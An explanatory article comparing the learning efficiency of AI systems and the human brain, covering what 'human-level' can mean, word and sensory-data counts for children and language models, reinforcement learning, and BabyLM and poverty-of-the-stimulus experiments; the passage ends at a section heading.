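# Do AI Systems Learn as Efficiently as the Human Brain? What "As Good as a Human Brain" Can Mean, and What It Does to AI Forecasts

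## What it can mean to say that an AI is as good as a human brain

Learning efficiency is how much skill a learner gains per unit of some resource (data, actions, computation or energy), given what it started with. Researchers use it to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people, usually with the human brain as the standard. The comparison also matters to forecasting, because some of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI start from an estimate of how much computation a brain performs and then work out when machines will be able to perform as much.

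People who answer the question "Is AI as good as a human brain yet?" measure different things, so a yes or no isn't enough. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in the journal *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, answers yes. According to Erika Johnson's account for their university, UC San Diego, they look for breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within each), and they find both in current large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They don't require perfection or universal mastery, since no individual person has either. In their view, a general intelligence may or may not be efficient, and efficiency is not part of the definition.

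*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, denies that success on tasks is enough to show intelligence. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI with a human-like range of abilities.) ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents a test built from unfamiliar games, takes a third position by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that matched every professional at work, but only after a thousand lifetimes of examples, would meet the first standard but not the third.

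So a reader can accept every test result that Chen and colleagues rely on and still answer no. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about how well a good score on one set of problems predicts performance on the next. For people it predicts well, since someone who wins medals at mathematics can be trusted to add up a shopping bill. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for AI. In one of her examples, Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to primary-school problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Such examples date quickly. The Apple tests came before language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, so they don't show that a medal-winning model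 makes the same mistakes. ARC Prize Foundation also considers "jagged" an imprecise word for the pattern, because models are strong where one would expect, in domains that the training data cover well and where a program can check the answer exactly. On either account, one impressive result is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it would be of a person's.

### How a language model learns, and how a person does

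A language model is a neural network, a program that passes lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion of them. People often compare a parameter to a synapse, the junction between two brain cells, though the two are only loosely similar. Before training, the parameters are random, so the output is meaningless.

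Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than an English word, and feed the network one stretch at a time. For each stretch, the network outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right token. The error is 1 bit if *p* is one half and 10 bits if *p* is 1 in 1,024. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining runs through billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens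 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

The resulting model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a way of manufacturing data, in which developers use computation to find good answers and then train the model to predict them. A common form of the method has the model try each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

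Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If the chance of success on one attempt is *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 63% of the time. If *q* is one in a million, that falls to about 0.1%, and there is almost nothing to reinforce. Patel explains that this is why developers buy large quantities of worked examples from human experts.

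A model can also learn without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a page describing a notation that is new to it can often use that notation for the rest of the session. This takes very little data, but the learning doesn't carry over to the next session, so someone has to supply the page again.

A person's development is not divided into stages this way. A child acts, watches what happens, asks questions, and goes on learning while using what it has learned. Mitchell emphasizes that people seek information, intervene in the world, have bodies, and care how things turn out, while a model in pretraining predicts the next token of text its developers chose. The contrast is weaker for reinforcement learning, which lets a model act and learn from the consequences, though mostly in narrow settings that developers have built for the purpose.

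The stages make it hard to measure how much data a model needs to learn something. A model that picks up a notation from one page has already been trained on trillions of tokens, so the amount of data it needed depends on whether the count includes that earlier training.

### Six senses of "as good as"

People who compare AI with the brain usually have one of the following in mind.

| Sense | What one counts | What parity would mean |
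|---|---|---|
| Equal results | Quality of the finished work | The system does the task as well as the person, however it came to be able to |
| Equal data to learn | Examples, words or hours of recordings | The system reaches the same skill from as few examples |
| Equal actions to learn | Moves in an unfamiliar environment | The system finds out how the place works, and succeeds, in as few moves |
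| Equal cost to run | Computation per second, or watts | The system uses no more than a working brain |
| Equal cost to learn | Total computation, or total energy | Training uses no more than growing up does |
| Equal breadth | The range of tasks at a set standard | The system covers what a person can do or learn to do |

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division on results and on running cost, but it has never learned anything. Patel offers sample efficiency, the second row, as one definition of intelligence. Today's language models do well on the first row in many kinds of work, but they do badly on sample efficiency because they train on vastly more text than any person encounters in a lifetime.

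The two rows about computation need separate units. FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, suits learning, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, suits running. The computation needed to run the same model can vary widely from one question to the next. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this takes more computation at the time of use.

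A claim that picks one row is still vague. It also has to specify the level of skill, the exact resource, the person the AI is compared with and the starting point.

Whether an AI is as good as a human brain can depend on the level of skill at which the two are compared. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people with a GPT model on the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers that fit a hidden rule and judges which other numbers fit it too. The study measured both against a Bayesian model, a mathematical learner that weighs every candidate rule by how well it accounts for the examples. People's judgments stayed about equally close to this model's however many numbers they saw. GPT's were further away after one number, but about as close as people's after four. An experiment that gave every player four numbers would have found no gap. Whenever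 two learning curves meet, a comparison that stops at "competent" may come out differently from one that stops at "expert".

The resource needs to be specified just as carefully. The ARC Prize Foundation mentions data, time, computation and risk as things a learner might try to limit, but makes what it calls an opinionated choice to fold them all into action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to finish an unfamiliar game. This measure penalises blind trial and error, and it can be applied to both people and machines. But it doesn't count a system's reasoning steps, tool calls or internal retries as moves. Two systems with identical scores could differ a thousandfold in computation, so a result on this test is little evidence about the fourth and fifth rows of the table.

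The claim also depends on which people the AI is compared with. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues have in mind an ordinary individual, who can't do everything. For ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series, the designers checked the tasks on more than 400 people without special training. Other comparisons use specialists, or the best answer from a group. A system can be well above one of these standards and below another, and headlines about "human level" AI rarely make clear which one is meant. Even when the right person is chosen, a test can mislead if its makers had only people in mind. Mitchell points out that a bar exam rests on the unstated assumption that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet.

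### Chollet's definition and the problem of the starting point

The starting point causes the most trouble, and one definition of intelligence deals with it head-on. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet, later a co-founder of ARC Prize Foundation, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Skill alone doesn't settle the matter. What counts is how much skill a learner acquires over some range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from one to the other. Priors are what the learner brings before the count of its experience begins, whether from evolution, design or earlier learning. Leaving out the weights and averages, the idea has this shape:

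intelligence ≈ (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

If the denominator left out priors, the measure would be easy to cheat. A programmer could write the answers to a test into a lookup table, which would score perfectly with no experience, and the formula would rank it above every human. When priors are included, the table gets no credit for knowledge that its programmer supplied. The numerator also becomes very small, because the table doesn't generalise to anything. The same reasoning applies to the less blatant case of a developer who gets a high score by using an enormous number of practice problems.

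The definition is hard to apply because Chollet expressed priors and experience as quantities of information, using the length of the shortest program that could produce a given solution, and no general procedure can compute that length. In practice, test designers try to hold priors equal across players. ARC Prize Foundation restricts its games to what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist, that shapes have insides and outsides, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

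Holding priors equal works only up to a point. A person looking at a grid of coloured cells uses a visual system tuned by evolution and years of looking, while a language model may receive the same grid as rows of integers. The model can also have the advantage. When ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its older puzzles, the model's written reasoning correctly matched integers to colours, although the prompt did not give the mapping. The foundation concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training. By then the test no longer held priors equal, as its designers had intended it to.

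For language, the priors are even harder to pin down. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes it as known that people are born with powerful inductive biases, which are leanings towards some explanations over others before any evidence arrives. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes the child's prior as a set of expectations about what any language can be, wide enough to admit all languages and narrow enough that a child can learn one. An ordinary language model starts without such a prior, but pretraining can give it something similar. *Learning to Learn a Language* reports on a network trained only on randomly generated sequences, each from a new artificial "language". The network never saw natural language in training, yet it could learn to predict natural language from the text it was given. Its past experience was zero if we count only natural-language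 examples, but not if we count all sequences.

### A worked example

Suppose Learner A has already seen a billion examples of various things and needs 10 new ones to master a task, while Learner B has seen none and needs a million for the same task.

If we count only new examples, A needs 10 and B needs 1,000,000, so A is 100,000 times as efficient. If we count every example each has ever seen, A has used 1,000,000,010 and B 1,000,000, so B is about 1,000 times as efficient. Changing what we count shifts the ratio by a factor of 100 million, though neither learner has changed.

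Both counts are legitimate. The first should matter to an employer who has both learners available and a task to assign now, and the second to an engineer who has to build such a learner from nothing, at least if there is only one task to do. With many tasks, the same past examples can help with each one. Suppose A's billion examples help equally with every task, and B has to start afresh each time. After *n* tasks A has used 10⁹ + 10*n* examples and B has used 10⁶*n*, so from the 1,001st task on, A has used fewer examples in total as well.

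Which of these learners a person or an AI corresponds to depends on the comparison. A teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours is learner A when compared with a network that starts from random parameters, because the teenager has already spent some sixteen years seeing and moving. If the same teenager and a pretrained language model are each given a page of unfamiliar notation, both are learner A, though their prior learning differs. The main defence of current AI against the charge that it learns slowly is that many of the most dramatic ratios compare a learner that has prior learning with one that has none.

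Patel has two replies. First, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars as a teenager needs to learn to drive, even if all sixteen years of the teenager's life are counted. The second reply doesn't depend on how childhood is counted. Pretrained models have already seen their billion examples, so they should now need few new ones to learn further skills. Yet for each professional skill, developers still hire at least hundreds of experts to write sample answers and marking schemes, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. That would make today's models a third kind of learner, one that has seen a billion examples and still needs many thousands more. It would need more new examples than A and more examples in total than B.

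In-context learning is a problem for this argument, because models do learn from a page of text in that setting. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* likewise holds that pretraining can give a model biases suited to learning from a few examples. The answer may differ between picking up a notation and mastering a profession. The hiring is also weaker evidence than it looks. A company that will spread the cost of training over billions of sessions has good reason to buy far more data than competence requires, so the amount developers buy is only a loose guide to how much a model needs.

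## How much data a person and a language model learn from

Most published comparisons between people and language models count how much text the model was trained on, which is easier than finding out how much it needed. They divide the number of tokens in the training corpus by the number of words a person has heard and read, and the results range from about a thousand to about a million. The estimates assume broadly similar rates at which a person takes in language, and differ mainly in which person and which model they compare.

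### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel starts from 2,000 words an hour, heard or read. At sixteen waking hours a day, that makes

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

by the age of eighteen, which Patel gives as about 200 million tokens. (At roughly 1.3 tokens to an English word it would be nearer 270 million, a difference that hardly matters on this scale.) Patel sets this against the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens that go into frontier models, the most capable of their time. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as large as the person's intake, and one of 200 trillion is a million times as large. Patel's own summary, close to a millionfold, is the top of that range.

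The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated upper and lower bounds on how many words people take in, in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A child who hears little may get a tenth of that. By twenty the upper figure passes 200 million, and someone who has read two or three books a week since childhood might reach 400 million. Frank compared these figures with the training data of GPT-3, at 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, at a trillion. The gap was as much as five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for children and at least three for the most literate adults.

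The lowest ratio comes from Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, The Transcript Desk's edited transcript of a 2026 panel, he says human learning is a thousand times as efficient as a language model's. He reasoned that a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on trillions. His figure for a person is close to Patel's. At 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, hearing a billion words would take about 86 years.

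| Person | Words | Model | Tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole lifetime (Shazeer) | 1 billion | Unnamed, "trillions" | 1 trillion or more | 1,000 or more |
| Keen reader aged 20 (Frank) | 400 million | GPT-3 | 500 billion | 1,250 |
| Person reaching adulthood (Patel) | 200 million | Frontier model, low figure | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears little (Frank) | 6 million | Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 170,000 |
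| Person reaching adulthood (Patel) | 200 million | Frontier model, high figure | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

The ratio depends most on which model is chosen, varying by a factor of 400 between GPT-3 and the top of Patel's range. The choice of person changes it by a factor of up to about 170, mostly because of age and how much people talk around the child. Including reading at most doubles the person's total. Even a child who heard speech at 150 words a minute for every waking moment would have heard about 950 million words by eighteen, and a 10-trillion-token corpus would still be 10,000 times as large.

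These ratios compare how much data each learner is exposed to, which measures sample efficiency only if both end up with the same skill. A frontier model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of medicine and law, which no child does. Shazeer allowed for such differences by speaking of "roughly similar capabilities", better in some areas and worse in others. The ratio has also grown since 2023 because developers added text, and the models got better as they did so. It would be odd to conclude that the newer models are worse learners. A cleaner comparison gives both learners the same number of words and measures the resulting skill, as some researchers have done with children and small models. Still, a difference in breadth would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 50,000.

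### Counting the senses

A count of words leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known attempt to include sensory data. He assumed that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁵ bytes. He compared this with a corpus of 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. By this estimate, the child has received about fifty times as much data. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing the world and acting in it, and much less from language.

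By July 2026, LeCun's estimates no longer had the child ahead. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he put the child's visual intake and all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. His estimate for the text was five times the earlier figure, while his estimate for the child had fallen to a tenth of its earlier value. The lower estimate for the child is close to what direct measurements of the retina imply.

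Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured how much information a guinea pig's retina sends to the brain. They recorded from retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve and which signal in brief pulses called spikes. They showed the retina short films that imitated natural motion, such as the sweep of a scene when the eye jumps, and ran each film 60 to 100 times. To get a cell's information rate, they took the variety in its spike patterns and subtracted the variety between repeats of the same film, which is noise. Different cell types averaged between 6 and 13 bits a second. With about 100,000 fibres, the whole nerve would carry about 875,000 bits a second. A human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so it would carry close to 10 million bits a second, if human cells behave like a guinea pig's and each one signals independently of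 its neighbours.

LeCun's figure of 20 megabytes a second is 80 bits a second for each fibre in the two optic nerves, eight times the rate that Koch and colleagues found. The table shows the total data at each rate by the age of twelve, when a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds. It compares these totals with a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest that developers of openly released models had reported by mid-2026. Each token takes about 16 bits to store but holds only about 4 bits of information, because a good predictor can guess much of what comes next.

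| | LeCun's 2024 rate | Guinea-pig rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres in one optic nerve | 1 million | 1 million |
| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Allowance for the second eye | × 2 | × 1.2, since both eyes see nearly the same scene |
| Bits per second | 160 million | 12 million |
| Total bits by age 12 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ratio to the text as stored (6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits) | 50 | about 4 |
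| Ratio to the information in the text (1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits) | 200 | 15 |

On these figures, a twelve-year-old has taken in roughly 4 to 15 times as much through the eyes as a large model has through text. The higher ratio looks fairer because it compares information with information, but it still favours vision. The text estimate of 4 bits per token excludes whatever the preceding text makes predictable. Koch and colleagues looked at one cell at a time, over spike patterns lasting up to 40 milliseconds, so their method doesn't account for neighbouring cells responding to overlapping patches of a scene, or for a kitchen looking much the same as it did a minute ago. Removing what is predictable from the visual estimate as thoroughly as from the text estimate would shrink the child's lead and might eliminate it.

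The rate per fibre is uncertain too. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* found a median of 7.5 bits a second in awake mice, which fits the guinea-pig result. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* collects other measurements, ranging from about 2 bits a second in rabbits shown flashing spots to about 21 in one group of guinea-pig cells. These differences could make the total several times higher or lower.

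Where one measures matters far more. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an estimate by Zheng and Meister that the light receptors in one eye produce about 1.6 billion bits a second, while human behaviour such as typing or speaking runs at about 10. *The restless brain* puts the output of the retina at a million bits a second, and the amount that reaches the input layer of the visual cortex at 10,000. Over the same twelve years, 10,000 bits a second comes to an eightieth of the information in the text corpus. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) uses the rate for behaviour, converting 10 bits a second into one token a second from a vocabulary of 1,024. That would be 200 million tokens by the age of twelve, the same as Patel's count of words to adulthood. The match is coincidental, and the brain may well learn from signals that never show in what a person says or does. But a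 sensory total means little unless its author says where along this path it was measured.

### Do the extra bits teach anything?

*On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) uses a count of sensory data to argue that children don't learn from less data than language models. In its example, a three-year-old who has been awake for 47 million seconds would have to take in about 474,000 bits a second to match Llama 65B, a Meta model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rate in the table above, 12 million bits a second, is far higher than that but slightly below the 13.5 million needed to match a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. So by this measure, a three-year-old has taken in more data than a 2023 model and slightly less than a large 2026 one.

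*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) calls raw sensory bitrate meaningless because nearly all the input is redundant. Someone who looks at a computer screen for an hour receives billions of bits and learns very little from most of them. The essay points out that image models work well after reducing a picture to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. On that basis, one picture a second at 250 tokens each would give a person about 95 billion tokens by age eighteen. Patel likewise puts the total, including the senses, at tens to hundreds of billions. By this count, frontier models again learn from more data than a person does, by a factor of at least a hundred. The ranking reverses because twelve million bits a second counts everything the optic nerves send, while 250 tokens a second counts roughly what a network needs to tell what is in the picture.

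*On the efficiency of human intelligence* addresses the point about redundancy by arguing that internet text is repetitive too, since people write about the same few subjects day after day. It adds that repetition may help a learner work out what matters. That is reasonable, but visual input is much more redundant than text. Two articles about the same football match still differ in most of their sentences, while two successive seconds of looking at a wall are almost identical.

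People blind from birth are not far behind everyone else in intelligence, even though vision makes up most of every sensory total above. This is better evidence than any calculation against the idea that the sheer quantity of sensory data produces human intelligence. Patel says that blind and deaf people may lack skills tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as others. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a more cautious claim, that they do much worse on language tasks but their fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) is often normal. People who are both deaf and blind strengthen the argument, because they get almost all their sensory data from touch, smell and taste.

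One reply from defenders of the sensory count is that blind people still have a great deal of experience of the physical world. A blind child drops things, climbs, hears where a voice comes from and finds out what happens when a cup tips over. LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, possibly even a simulated one. Such grounding doesn't require eyes. The other senses may also supply a lot of data. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* counts about 4 million touch receptors, each on or off once a second, which would come to 8 × 10¹⁴ bits by the age of twelve, slightly more than the storage needed for 40 trillion tokens. But this total is measured at the receptors. In the eye, the equivalent count is more than a hundred times what the optic nerve carries, so the touch total probably needs a similar cut.

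Another reply is that the best-known case, the deafblind American writer Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was nineteen months old. By then, at the guinea-pig rate and ten waking hours a day, her eyes had sent her brain about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, more than the information in the whole text corpus. The argument should rest instead on people deafblind from birth, who never received this early input.

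A defender can also say that blind people learn about the visible world from sighted people, through language. Fridman raised a related point with LeCun, that language is already a compressed account of what people have perceived. This is true, but it doesn't help explain the gap, because a language model has the same accounts in far greater quantity.

Blind people show that a person can reach general intelligence without most of the bits in a sensory count. This refutes the claim that children seem to learn efficiently only because their visual input wasn't counted. It doesn't show that sight is useless to sighted children, or that the first small part of any sense contributes little. It also does little to weaken LeCun's narrower claim that a system trained on text will be poor at predicting and handling physical objects.

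Patel extends the argument to language by saying that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens. This argument is weaker, because a deaf child in a signing family may see as much language as a hearing child hears. Frank's lower bound is better evidence, since children who hear only about 6 million words by age five can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

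Finally, a comparison that counts what a child sees should also count the images and video a model trains on. The comparisons above use text alone, but many current models train on much more. On the Google panel, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind described Gemini Omni as a model trained jointly to understand text and to generate video. Oriol Vinyals recalled an early Google project that trained fifty image models on 300 million pictures. A person looking at one picture a second for sixteen hours a day would need about fourteen years to see them all, and the pictures were far more varied than one person's surroundings over that time. Published estimates of the sensory gap rarely include this data, so they tend to overstate how much more sensory data a child receives than a model.

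### Data for each added skill

The counts so far cover pretraining and childhood, when the learner starts with very little. They don't include the extra data a learner needs for one more skill. To teach a model such a skill, developers supply expert demonstrations and practice tasks, and the model makes many attempts at each task.

Patel illustrates how specific the demonstrations are with job listings from Mercor and Surge, which recruit experts to produce training data. The companies seek specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and management consultants to draft market research. The experts also write out their reasoning. Patel compares the model to a person who needs millions of practice tasks to learn to polish a Word file. That number is illustrative, not measured, but the industry that sells such data earns billions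 of dollars a year.

The attempts come from reinforcement learning. In a widely used version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model produces a batch of answers to one task, and a checker scores each of them. The training program then compares every score with the average of the batch:

advantage = (score − batch average) ÷ spread of scores in the batch

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer passes or every answer fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from the batch. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most 1 bit of information, and only when the model succeeds about half the time. At a success rate of 1 in 100, it carries about 0.08 bits, for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. Getting so little information from each answer helps explain why a model makes hundreds or thousands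 of attempts at each task. A student who gets a problem wrong, by contrast, can usually read the solution and see which step failed.

The size of the gap again depends on whether one counts attempts or tasks. Suppose a model works through 10,000 tasks with 500 attempts at each, while a student does 1,000 exercises twice. The model has made 5 million attempts to the student's 2,000, or 2,500 times as many, but it has received only ten times as many tasks. The model produces the attempts itself, which takes computation, so the larger ratio matters to a company short of chips. A company short of experts will care about the smaller one, because people have to write the tasks and the demonstrations.

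The difference is starker in robotics, which has no internet-sized stock of examples. According to Patel, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and still don't have robots that can do complex, open-ended work. But the person already knows how to see a cup and reach for it, and the robot's model has to learn much of that from the demonstrations.

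In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun argues that training on experts' answers becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows, because there is always a long tail of questions that nobody prepared for. That follows if each new question needs its own examples. The cost is less worrying if practice on one kind of question helps with the next, and there is some evidence that it does. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told the same panel that a model trained on even a little of an unusual kind of data, such as genomic sequences or laser scans, handles more of that data much better. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites experiments in which a model learns to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book, which is less material than most human students get.

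Some skills are cheaper to teach a model than others, perhaps because more of the skill is written down. A grammar book states the rules of a language, and a model can apply them as it reads. Much of what makes securities filings good exists only in the habits of the lawyers who draft them, so developers have to pay lawyers to write examples.

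## What children and language models learn from the same number of words

Some researchers train a small model from scratch on about as many words as a child hears, then give it tests that children or adults have also taken. If the model did as well as a child, that would suggest developers need trillions of tokens mainly to give models broad knowledge. If it did worse, then either the model learns less from each word or the child also learns from something besides words.

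### The BabyLM challenge

The best-known attempt is BabyLM, a contest that has run every year since 2023. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. A child who hears a million words a month, Frank's upper estimate, reaches 10 million before the age of one and 100 million at about eight. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes an official corpus with 29 million words of talk with young children, 26 million of children's stories and 20 million of film subtitles. The rest comes from adult conversation and a simplified Wikipedia. Teams can use other texts instead if they stay within the word limit.

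The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical point, as in "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". The model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover reading comprehension, everyday knowledge, the past tense of invented verbs, and how closely a model's predictions track human reading times.

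In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), the model with the highest BLiMP scores is GPT-BERT, which scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%. Charpentier and colleagues report that some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which had trained on trillions of tokens. The extra text therefore made little difference on BLiMP, but it helped considerably on the comprehension tests, where the small models scored below both Llama and people.

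GPT-BERT trains on two tasks, predicting the next token and filling in hidden tokens from the words on either side. An ordinary GPT-2 model, which only predicts the next token, scored 75% after 100 million words, while another gap-filling model reached 80% after 10 million. The better training method made more difference than ten times as much text, so at least part of the shortfall comes from particular methods rather than from neural networks in general. But a listener hasn't yet heard the later words that gap-filling models use, so GPT-2's 75% is arguably the fairer score to compare with a child's.

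The word limit is also loose, because models can read the same text repeatedly. Since 2025, models in the larger track have been limited to about ten passes through their text, or a billion words in total. Before that, there was no cap on rereading. The organisers had argued that people also revisit in memory what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified treating memory as equivalent to ten complete rereadings.

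Many teams have tried to imitate childhood by training models on easy texts before hard ones, which researchers call curriculum learning. It was the most popular approach again in 2025, but the best entries instead changed the model's architecture or training task. Teams have sorted texts by sentence length, range of vocabulary and depth of grammatical nesting, but none of these orderings has helped consistently. Adjusting the training to the model's own errors works better. One 2025 winner kept hiding the words the model was worst at predicting.

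Training on images hasn't helped either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a corpus that pairs text with images, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the entries that used images beat the organisers' baseline models. If sensory data were the main reason children need so few words, one might have expected images to help. The evidence is thin, because few teams entered and because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling real objects.

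Feedback looks more promising. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues had a small model write 331,200 short stories while a larger Llama model scored each one for readability, coherence and creativity. After reinforcement learning with 1 million words of input, a model pretrained on 90 million words scored higher than one pretrained on 500 million, so the feedback helped at least as much as another 410 million words of ordinary training. A model pretrained on only 20 million words hardly improved. But the same Llama model gave both the training scores and the final scores, and it had been trained on far more text than any child reads.

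The fourth round, in 2026, adds a track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. Eighteen teams entered a separate Chinese contest. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports a winning score of 61 out of 100 for language understanding. Gap-filling models won all three tracks.

### Grammar that children rarely hear

BLiMP averages over many constructions, including common ones that a learner could pick up by imitation. Linguists have long been more interested in rules that children master despite hardly ever hearing a sentence that distinguishes the correct rule from the alternatives. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" has to refer to the girl, and "himself" would be wrong even though the sentence also mentions a boy. Sentences that could teach this rule, which linguists call binding, make up about 0.07% of a child-sized corpus. The argument from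 the poverty of the stimulus holds that children must therefore be born with some knowledge of grammar.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested this with four such rules. They built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters transcribed speech, and removed every sentence that directly demonstrated one of the rules. They also used an unfiltered corpus of 100 million words. They trained GPT-2-type models on each corpus and scored them on sentence pairs, as in BLiMP. The table compares the results with those of GPT-2 itself, which learned from 40 gigabytes of text (perhaps 7 billion words), and with those of older experiments with children.

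| Rule | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M | GPT-2 | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding ("himself", "herself") | 53% | 58% | 65% | 73% | 78% | 58% (age 4 to 4½) | 89% (age 6 to 6½) |
| Yes/no questions from complex sentences | 56% | 55% | 54% | 52% | 79% | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) |
| Limits on "who" and "what" questions | 68% | 72% | 72% | 82% | 95% | 55–67% (about 3) | 78–93% (about 4) |
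| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 78% | 70% | 85% | 92% | 44% | no figure | no figure |

The models did better than chance on all four rules after 10 million words with no direct demonstrations. Restoring the demonstrations made no consistent difference. So a next-word predictor can learn something about these rules from the indirect evidence in ordinary talk, contrary to an assumption in the strongest versions of the argument.

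The models learned much more slowly than children, however. Children improve from 58% to 89% on binding in about two years, and even a child who hears a lot of speech hears about 24 million words in that time. The models needed another 90 million words to improve from 53% to 73%, and GPT-2, trained on roughly seventy times that much text, scored only five points higher. The small models did not improve on yes/no questions as the corpus grew.

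Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly, because the children in these experiments produced sentences or acted them out with toys, while the models only had to rank one sentence above another. Guessing would score 50% on the models' task but less on forming questions, where there are many possible wrong answers, so a child who scores 38% isn't doing worse than chance. Comparing how fast each learner improves is safer, and the children improve much faster.

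Bazin and colleagues argue that the same BabyLM results, and others like them, don't refute the poverty of the stimulus, because no model has reached adult accuracy from the amount of text a child gets. The two papers mostly disagree about what standard a model has to meet. Beating chance is enough to show that the input contains usable evidence, but an explanation of how children learn would have to account for their reaching 89% accuracy by the age of six.

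### Accelerating returns in word learning

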